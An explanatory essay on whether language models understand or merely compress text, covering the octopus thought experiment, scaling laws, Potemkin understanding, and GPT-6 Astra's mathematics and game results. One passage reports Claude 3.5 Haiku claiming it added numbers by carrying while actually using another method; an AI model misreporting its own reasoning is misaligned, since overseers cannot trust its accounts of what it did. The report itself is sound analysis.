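The computing budget separates this from Solomonoff's theory. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output is simple for an observer with unlimited computing power, but a limited observer who doesn't know the starting number can find no pattern in it. The budget also explains why the order of the data can matter, which was the objection to Sutskever's talk. Language models learn English better from left to right than backwards, although the shortest program for the text is practically the same length in both directions.

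A limited learner may also need to learn more structure than there is in the process that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and small groups of cells travel across the grid like objects. An unlimited learner could predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of object and how they behave. This complicates the third step of the argument about language models, because the structure that helps a model predict the data need not be the rule that produced it.

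Finzi and colleagues expect data with more epiplexity to help on unfamiliar tasks, because a model may be able to reuse the procedures it has learned. They report that epiplexity correlates with out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, and that it helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. Some ways of ordering the same data increased both epiplexity and OOD performance while making the training loss worse. But they describe epiplexity as "a measure of information, not a guarantee of OOD generalization to specific tasks", because a model may extract much structure that is irrelevant to the task.

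Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the idea in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) by training separate small models on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers. Epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average scores on seven other tests, but with only five data points, the result barely reaches the usual threshold for significance. The group then wrote a program that estimates during training which kinds of text will add the most epiplexity and selects more of them. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests with this method, 42.8 with the best earlier one and 42.2 with no selection. With 124 million parameters, the lead over the earlier method was 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

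These gains are small, and the tests are only mildly unfamiliar, since questions about science and common sense resemble much of what is on the web. The study modestly supports the idea that structure transfers, but choosing data for its structure doesn't yet make a model much better at tasks unlike its training.

### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023 the writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* that ChatGPT is a "blurry JPEG" of the web. He began with a photocopier that used lossy compression. When workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres on the copy. To save space, the machine had stored one label and reused it for others that looked similar. The copy was legible, so the errors were hard to notice. Chiang thought a language model's false statements were errors of the same kind, and that its rewording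 made it seem to understand material it had only stored approximately.

He did accept that compression can require understanding. The best way to shorten a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those. But GPT-3 did badly on sums with large numbers, so he concluded that it hadn't learned the rules. That example is now out of date, because later models can work through a long sum step by step, but what a model keeps and what it loses is still an open question.

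Whether a language model is lossy depends on how one uses it. With an arithmetic-coded file, Chinchilla restores Wikipedia exactly. The file takes 83 megabytes per gigabyte of text and holds the information the model couldn't predict. Without the file, the model has to fill the gaps with plausible guesses, much as the photocopier did. The loss may be greater for unfamiliar text, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

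Defenders of lossy compression, including Conklin, reply that losing detail is how a system forms general ideas. Someone who remembered every dog in full would still need to ignore most of the differences to have a concept of a dog. The language models that Morris's group trained are consistent with this view, but Nanda's addition network learned its rule even though it had spare capacity. A JPEG file also discards most of a photograph without forming any concept of what is in it, so discarding detail helps only if the right details are discarded.

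For many purposes, the exact wording of a text doesn't matter, so a compressor can discard it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that a lossy copy of an image departs from an original, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has no single correct version. Its question-and-answer method can sometimes convey a model's response in fewer than 10 bits. Ten bits can hold only ten yes-or-no answers, so the receiving model must already contain nearly everything in the response.

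Names, dates and measurements, such as the size of a room on a floor plan, often follow no pattern. A compressor that keeps only structure will therefore drop them first, even when they are what the reader wanted to know.

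## The octopus thought experiment and the debate over understanding

A program can reproduce a floor plan exactly without understanding what a room is. Bender and Koller think much the same is true of language models and text in general, and that neither larger models nor more text would change this. If they are right, the structure a model finds is only structure within the text, and the argument from compression does not show that the model understands what the text means.

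### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It eventually predicts B's replies very accurately, and it notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may be interchangeable. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A's messages as if it were B.

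The octopus manages small talk because the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. It sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similarly worded messages that way, and A accepts the reply. When an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it much the same question in 2019.

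The argument behind the story can be set out in four lines:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. The training data of a language model contains only linguistic form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover that relation, however much of it there is.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

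The third line is the one that needs defending, since data that contains only form might still hold plenty of clues to what the form is about. Bender and Koller support it with another example, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They think this is plainly unfair, because the code doesn't include what the programs do when they run.

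Someone pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They conceded that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. That condition looks too strict. Suppose a test checks that add(3, 4) equals 7. The 7 is a token like any other, so ordinary training rewards a model for predicting it, even if nobody has told the model what a test is. The most reliable way to predict the 7 is to work out what the function returns.

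Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's replies will sooner or later reveal its lack of understanding. Guerzhoy (2024) applies this prediction to GPT-4 and its contemporaries in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a paper about teaching the debate. On this view, complicated enough questions would expose their shallow understanding too. GPT-2's reply about the bear seemed to confirm the prediction, but today's chat assistants give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the assistants learned from internet text, which contains a lot of advice about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages.

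Their reason for the prediction is weaker. They think that because people always have new things to talk about, an octopus that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true of a system that stores its conversations, like Block's machine, but not of one that computes its replies, as Nanda's network computes sums it has never seen. The dispute is over whether such a system would thereby have learned meaning.

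### Parrots and the Chinese room

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Bender quotes this definition again in a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*.

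The parrot comparison adds a claim about mechanism, that the system merely recombines what it has heard. The octopus could still be a careful thinker that lacks any contact with land. The claim about mechanism is much easier to test, and it fits some models better than others. A model that backs off to shorter and shorter n-grams does stitch phrases together by their frequencies, but the addition network works differently, by turning numbers into angles and adding them.

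Bender rejects the way many people use the phrase "stochastic parrot". She writes that she has never said "AI is a stochastic parrot", and that she meant the phrase to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to produce text. She has since added another description, "synthetic text extruding machine".

The Chinese room argument, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, is older than the octopus thought experiment and makes a broader claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, someone who knows only English sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. To people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, can't understand language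 either. According to the same entry, he also concludes that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

Searle's conclusion covers every computer program, whatever its training data, but Bender and Koller allow that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with the right experience. They also question his assumption that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, since they doubt that a system trained only on form could ever produce answers that good.

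The usual objection to Searle is that the person in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. McDermott defends the lookup table in a similar way. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* concludes that language models fatally undermine Searle's argument. They do weaken one source of its appeal, which is that readers naturally picture the room's instructions as a long list of rules that mention only the shapes of characters. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network, and some of what it computes, such as the board in Othello-GPT, corresponds to a situation that the symbols describe. Searle would say that these internal states are just more symbols, and no experiment on a network's behaviour could show that he was wrong.

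### A detective novel and a missing point

Hinton and Sutskever start from the same training task and reach the opposite conclusion. Hinton has argued that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the words before it. Sutskever calls text a "projection of the world" and illustrates the idea with an example, retold by Queloz and Beckmann, in which a model is given a detective novel up to the line where the detective names the culprit and has to predict the name. To do this reliably, the model has to keep track of the facts, the lies and everyone's motives, rather than guess "the butler" because butlers are often guilty.

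If there are eight suspects and the model gives each the same probability, the loss on the culprit's name is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the model uses the clues to give the culprit a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits. Solving the murder lowers the loss, so training should favour it.

Williamson makes the same argument with two textbooks. One is a 1909 algebra book that opens with a monkey called Genius. If a word is missing from the opening, the reader has almost no clues to what it was, so filling it in is a matter of statistical guessing. He thinks most people imagine this kind of guessing when they first hear about next-token prediction, and that it makes "stochastic parrot" sound right.

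Williamson's other example comes from Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*. A token is missing from a proof about curves. Any mathematician can see that it should be the name of a point, but the paragraph doesn't settle which one. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain. If four points were equally plausible from the paragraph alone, encoding the token would take 2 bits without the geometry and almost none with it. Williamson concludes that next-token prediction can require any amount of understanding.

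In both examples, a model that has read the textbook, or a review of the novel, can fill in the answer from memory. For a new novel or proof, the argument about what perfect prediction would require is persuasive. But no model predicts perfectly, and developers judge pretraining by the average loss.

### What a rare token is worth

Reasoning, like the rare sums that a generalisation bound would not detect, has little effect on a model's average loss. If one token in 1,000 needs reasoning, and a model that can't reason needs 5 extra bits to encode each of those tokens, its loss rises by only 0.005 bits per token. The effect is even smaller in the detective novel, where saving 2.85 bits on the culprit's name lowers the average over 100,000 tokens by about 0.00003 bits. A model could therefore have an excellent loss without being able to work out the culprit in any detective novel. Vafa's taxi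 networks are a real example of very good prediction without the underlying structure, since they found shortest paths but had no coherent map of Manhattan.

The reply is that small gains matter more as models improve. Williamson gives the usual form of the scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Learning to reason about the rare tokens lowers the loss by 0.005 bits, which is 1 per cent of the improvement still available to a model 0.5 bits above L∞ but a quarter of what is available to a model 0.02 bits above it. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, further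 progress has to come from harder tokens.

The average saving is small, but over a trillion training tokens, 0.005 bits per token adds up to 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. A reasoning mechanism that saves this much would reduce L(M) + L(D|M) as long as it takes up less than 625 megabytes of the model. The occasions when it helps are rare, but each time one comes up, training corrects the model for the full 5-bit error.

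This reply shows that training rewards reasoning, but reasoning may not be the most compact way to reduce the loss. Solving a murder and proving a theorem in geometry require different kinds of reasoning, and if a thousand kinds share the saving equally, each has to fit into 625 kilobytes. Shortcuts can also save some of the same bits. For example, a rule that the culprit is usually someone the reader met early on and had no reason to suspect might cut the loss on the name from 3 bits to 2, which leaves less to gain from following the clues. Nobody knows L∞ for real text, so nobody can say how much of a model's remaining loss comes from poor reasoning and how much from the unpredictability of the text.

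Reinforcement learning changes how much each token counts. When training grades only the final answer to a problem, a model can't make up for getting the important token wrong by getting 999 easy ones right.

### What might connect a model's words to the world

A model that solves every murder might still not meet Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, which depends on how the model's words relate to things outside language. The replies to Bender and Koller reject different parts of their argument.

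Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject the definition of meaning behind the thought experiment. They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. Someone can understand "widow" without having met one, by knowing that a widow was once married and that her spouse has died. Text contains many such relations. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, are sympathetic to this view, which they trace to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure among others. They borrow a sentence from a schoolmaster's 1903 essay, "The gostak distims the doshes". Nobody knows what it means, but any English speaker can infer that doshes can be counted and that the gostak distims them.

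The sentence also shows the limits of conceptual role, since a person who had read a thousand pages about doshes might still be unable to pick one out in a room. The octopus has the same problem with coconuts. It seems to know only part of what "coconut" means, and how much the missing part matters depends on the word. It matters more for "coconut" than for "widow", and perhaps not at all for "prime number". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) similarly concludes that the argument is convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. It also criticises researchers who cite the argument as if it concerned a fault in particular models. One group used it to motivate a new way of regularising a language model, but the model was still trained on form alone.

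Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) instead question whether the training data is only form. They draw on a philosophical view that words get their reference partly from the community that uses them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. The text a model is trained on was written by people who were talking about elms, so the model's word "elm" might refer to elms too.

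This may be right about reference, but it doesn't show that the model understands much. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he knew little about them. Inheriting a word's reference probably also requires intending to use the word as other people do. Otherwise, a parrot that had picked up "elm" would be talking about trees. Whether a language model has any such intention is as disputed as whether it understands.

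In a third group of replies, researchers deny that form carries too little information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets the octopus argument as saying that a text-only model can't represent the things words are about because it has no causal contact of the right sort with them. Søgaard, one of the researchers who repeated the Othello experiments, replied to this argument in 2023 that structure might make representation possible without such contact. For example, the lines and dots on a metro map stand for tracks and stations because they are connected in the same way.

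There is some evidence that models of text and models of images develop similar structures. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and an image model does the same for each picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that researchers can map one set of lists onto the other so precisely that a word's list can be used to retrieve pictures of the right thing. This bears on another of Bender and Koller's examples, a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought it obvious that such a system couldn't say how many dogs in a photograph were jumping. If the list for "dog" relates to the lists for other words much as the lists for pictures of dogs relate to those for other pictures, the system has a way to match the word to the pictures.

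The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers make the mapping. If they fit it using words and pictures they already know belong together, those pairs supply some of the connection that the text was missing. A mapping found without any pairs would be much stronger evidence. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They admit that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated sentences, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then have to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language.

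In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) suggests that a model could extract causal structure from text because training works like the method of difference, in which an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Across many sentences about dropped glasses, "shattered" tends to follow if the floor is stone and tends not to if it is carpet, while the colour of the glass makes no difference. A network that has to predict "shattered" will therefore come to rely on the floor and ignore the colour.

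Pietsch adds that this structure matches the world only if the training texts are well chosen. This condition is hard to meet because people write down what is worth mentioning. For example, nearly every dog has four legs, so hardly anyone writes "four-legged dog". Bender and Koller use the phrase to illustrate that words and things can have quite different frequencies.

The last reply is that the argument is correct but no longer describes the leading systems. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say that data linking text to perception or action could teach a system some meaning. Many current models are trained on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning lets them run code and observe the results. Passive exposure may not be enough, though. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television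 didn't learn German from it, and experiments in which toddlers learned a word from someone attending to the same object as them but not from a voice behind a screen. On this evidence, children need interaction with other people, which adding images to the training data doesn't provide.

Answering the objection this way weakens the explanation by compression. If a model's words get their meaning from images and actions, its understanding doesn't come from having compressed text.

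### Compression as a shadow

Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a subject means having a model of its structure that helps to predict it. They oppose the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" and see compression as a by-product, or "shadow", of comprehension. In their view, anyone who understands a subject can describe it more briefly because they don't need to store what they can predict.

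A short description doesn't necessarily show understanding of the subject it describes. The stenographer with Brahe's catalogue has found real patterns, but only in how astronomers write. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about ZIP files. A ZIP program detects repeated strings and common symbols, which are a kind of structure but have nothing to do with what the text is about. They call compression "promiscuous" because the same data can be compressed by exploiting different structures.

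They also allow for depth. Kepler's laws cover the planets, while Newton's cover planets, moons, comets and tides, and explain why Kepler's laws hold. Understanding is deeper when the model behind it is shorter, more accurate and covers more. Brevity alone isn't enough, as an example from logic shows. Every logical connective can be defined using a single one, written ↑, which means "not both". The list of basic symbols then has one entry, but "A or B" becomes

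(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

and longer statements become almost unreadable. The shorter L(M) has made L(D|M) longer. For everyday reasoning this is a false economy, though discovering that it could be done was a real advance in understanding logic itself.

On this account, the right question about a language model is which structure it has compressed, not whether it "merely compresses". An n-gram model captures which words occur next to each other. A model that captures English grammar has compressed a deeper structure, though still one of language, while a model that captures how engines work has compressed some of the structure of the world.

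Queloz and Beckmann don't expect a network's understanding to consist of short principles like Kepler's. They think people value such principles partly for social reasons, since experts have to show others that they can be trusted and teachers have to explain their subject. These reasons don't apply to a network trained only to predict, so it may develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows very good predictions but is too complicated for anyone to follow. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin's group found in models doing arithmetic might be an example, or it might be too shallow to count, because the definition sets no minimum amount of structure.

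### Tests designed to catch imitation

Queloz and Beckmann list the signs by which people usually judge understanding: explaining the principles, predicting new data, solving hard cases, answering "what if" questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. These signs work for judging people because a person can hardly produce all of them consistently without a mental model of the subject. A language model might produce them all without a mental model, or it might produce only some of them.

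In 2025, Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues gave one such mismatch the name Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model correctly defines a concept, such as a rhyme scheme, but then fails to apply it in ways that no person who understood the definition would. If models fail this way, exams that ask for definitions are a poor test of them, even though they are a fair test of people. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar mismatch between explaining and doing when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 but had actually used a different method.

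One reply is that the comparison overstates how consistent people are. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas mention earlier experiments in which nearly all the adults tested could define an even number, yet often took numbers like 798 to be odd. People who agreed that every three-sided polygon is a triangle left out lopsided ones when asked to pick triangles. Few would conclude that these adults don't understand evenness. But their mistakes follow a pattern: 798 has two odd digits, and the rejected triangles look untypical. Queloz and Beckmann count patterned errors as a sign of understanding. A model's failures would have to be checked case by case to see whether they are equally orderly.

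Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also ran a test in which they replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with random nonsense, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ing and -ed. When they asked a model to translate the whole passage into English, it turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

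In another case they used a sports article on the day it appeared, so no model could have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a story about American football and correctly restored "88 receptions for 884 yards" from "88 plonges for 884 spelchs". But it got the teams wrong and changed seven years of mediocrity to seasons of "steady growth", nearly the opposite. OpenAI's o3 turned a post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw into a question about the seasoning MSG. When the researchers left the word "Netherlands" in place, the translation was about Dutch smoked beef and otherwise very close.

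It is hard to see how a system that only stitches together remembered phrases could do this, because the phrases are nonsense. The researchers see pattern matching on this scale as an ingredient of intelligence in people and machines. They answer Chiang's "blurry JPEG" by saying that models have learned patterns for removing blur. Still, these are a few chosen examples, with the full results to follow, and Agüera y Arcas works at Google. The errors are also what one would expect from a system that reconstructs the most typical passage with a given grammatical skeleton, since it will get typical texts right but make mistakes where the writer had something unusual to say.

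Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, designed tasks in which the typical answer is wrong. They described invented languages in plain English, with rules that are rare or unknown in real languages, and asked models to write in them. They gave the models no sample sentences to imitate. One family of tasks tests whether a model distinguishes words it was told to use from words that merely appear in the prompt. In another, the model is told to disregard a familiar similarity in meaning. In the third, the model has to translate into a form that looks nothing like English while keeping the relations between the parts.

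Zimmerman and colleagues tested five set-ups, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and collected 50 answers per rule from each. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and most models followed most of the rules. The tasks were hard and results varied a lot between models, but some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers conclude that models can act on the content of an instruction even when familiar word patterns favour a different answer. They call this an existence proof, not evidence of human-like understanding. The results so far cover only some of the planned rules, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

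The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that language models are stochastic parrots, at least in the version that Bender disowns. It is weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because an instruction such as "put the verb last" is about words, the only things a text-only model has access to. The model can therefore connect the instruction to what it refers to, which the octopus could never do with a message about coconuts.

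## GPT-6 Astra on unsolved mathematics and unfamiliar games

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has solved previously unsolved mathematical problems and learned to play games without instructions, so it is a good test of whether such systems only repeat and blend what they have read. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts two newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, slightly ahead of Astra on one general index. But outside organisations ran the mathematics and game tests on Astra under published conditions, which makes its results easier to interpret than most.

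### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 of his conjectures that were still open. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

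Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, it resolved three more. One of these was Erdős's problem number 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed that it need not be.

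Reaching 5 out of 68 took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the main run, so the figure is not a score. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

Astra can't have recalled a published solution if none existed, but it is easy to miss one that does. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found solutions in the literature that Bloom didn't know about. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that, going by the published dates, the training data of every model tested ends before any of the 68 conjectures was solved. Astra also disproved one conjecture six times, using three distinct arguments, and proved another four times, again using three, which would be odd if it were retrieving a single obscure solution.

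None of this rules out recombination of known methods. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is short enough to show what recombination can look like. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. With k = 4, for example, any graph with more edges than points contains every tree with four points. Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

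1. Put the points in some order, and pick a later point that shares an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m × (n − 1)! ways to do this.
2. For any tree T with k points, the number of ways is also at most C(T) + (k − 2) × n!. Here C(T) counts the cases in which the points up to the one picked contain a copy of T that starts from the first point.
3. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, so 2m × (n − 1)! is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both by 2 × (n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain T.

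The second line needs its own proof, but counting one thing in two ways is a textbook technique. Mathematicians had that technique for 64 years and didn't find this way of using it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The same is true of human proofs, so recombining known methods hardly counts against Astra. The hard part is knowing what to combine, and a stored list of techniques wouldn't provide that knowledge.

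Results since September are more spectacular but harder to interpret. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI companies' announcements: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it a day later. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), and he admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. But he had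 worked with Claude for months, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

The Riemann proof is also 17 million lines long. If whoever understands a subject can describe it briefly, that length is evidence against understanding, but weak evidence, because a proof can be far longer in Lean than on paper. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could cite. The Riemann proof may contain a short idea that nobody has extracted yet, or it may be a case of what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding.

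A checked proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge of the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI released in September. The Lean code seems to be a valid solution, but it differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two proofs.

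### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games. Players have to find out what their actions do, and even what the goal is, by trying things. People can solve all of the games. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives these scores at different settings for how much the model reasons:

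| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses the record when it gets long.

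TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with effort at maximum. Many reports, including TNW's own, had also compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

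However, the article's title goes too far, because a harness can supply the ability itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3 per cent on the public games with as much human intelligence built in as possible. By contrast, ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as adding memory but no knowledge of the games. Astra first had to work out anything it remembers about a game, so the ability to discover the rules seems to lie in the model. Getting through a long game also takes a good memory, which the model and the harness provide together.

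Teoh's group argues that ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to form a compact summary of the present situation. The 37-point difference between the best scores fits this argument. The Standard harness makes Astra write such a summary, and Astra plays worse when it has to rely on it.

Even so, the summaries are impressive. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player faces. Researchers needed probes to find Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and had to edit that representation to show that the network used it. Astra's notes can be read directly, and in the Standard harness it has little else to rely on from one turn to the next.

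ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, one for combat and one for the guards' patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are literally compact approximations, but Astra wrote them during the game, from a small amount of experience. The four steps concern a model that compresses its training text, and don't explain why such a model should be able to write a new short description of something it has never encountered.

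### What reinforcement learning adds

Part of the explanation may be that Astra's abilities don't come only from pretraining. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra also uses a lot of computation per answer. Its first benchmark solution took 15 hours and cost $218.

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can often grade the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

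pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it is given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the reasoning that the trained models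 produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't take a model beyond the limits of its base, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can.

A model with many attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue's group therefore read the base model's answers to the hardest questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school word problems and 5 of 6 problems from a harder contest. That hand check covered only about thirty problems, too few to settle the matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained models did better than the base models even at large k, when each model had many attempts per problem.

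Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used artificial tasks in which they knew beforehand what the model could do. They taught a model operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. For example, if f reverses a word and g repeats it, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tactac". The model learned to solve new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, at least in a small artificial setting.

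The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) names the alternatives in its title, but they are hard to tell apart. For example, if each step of a ten-step solution succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 165 attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 95 per cent, the whole solution succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The model now solves problems that it almost never solved before, even though no single step is new.

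In its simplest form, reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything from a problem it fails on every attempt, because every attempt gets the same grade. One remedy is a curriculum that builds up to hard problems through easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model past the limits of its base model. Yue and colleagues also thought that longer training, with more interaction, might produce new abilities. Astra may well be an example of this, but testing that would require access to its base model.

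If Yue's group is right, pretraining supplies the abilities and later training makes them reliable. If the finding by Yuan's group also holds for large models, some of the ability to combine skills comes from grading, which the four steps of the argument from compression leave out.

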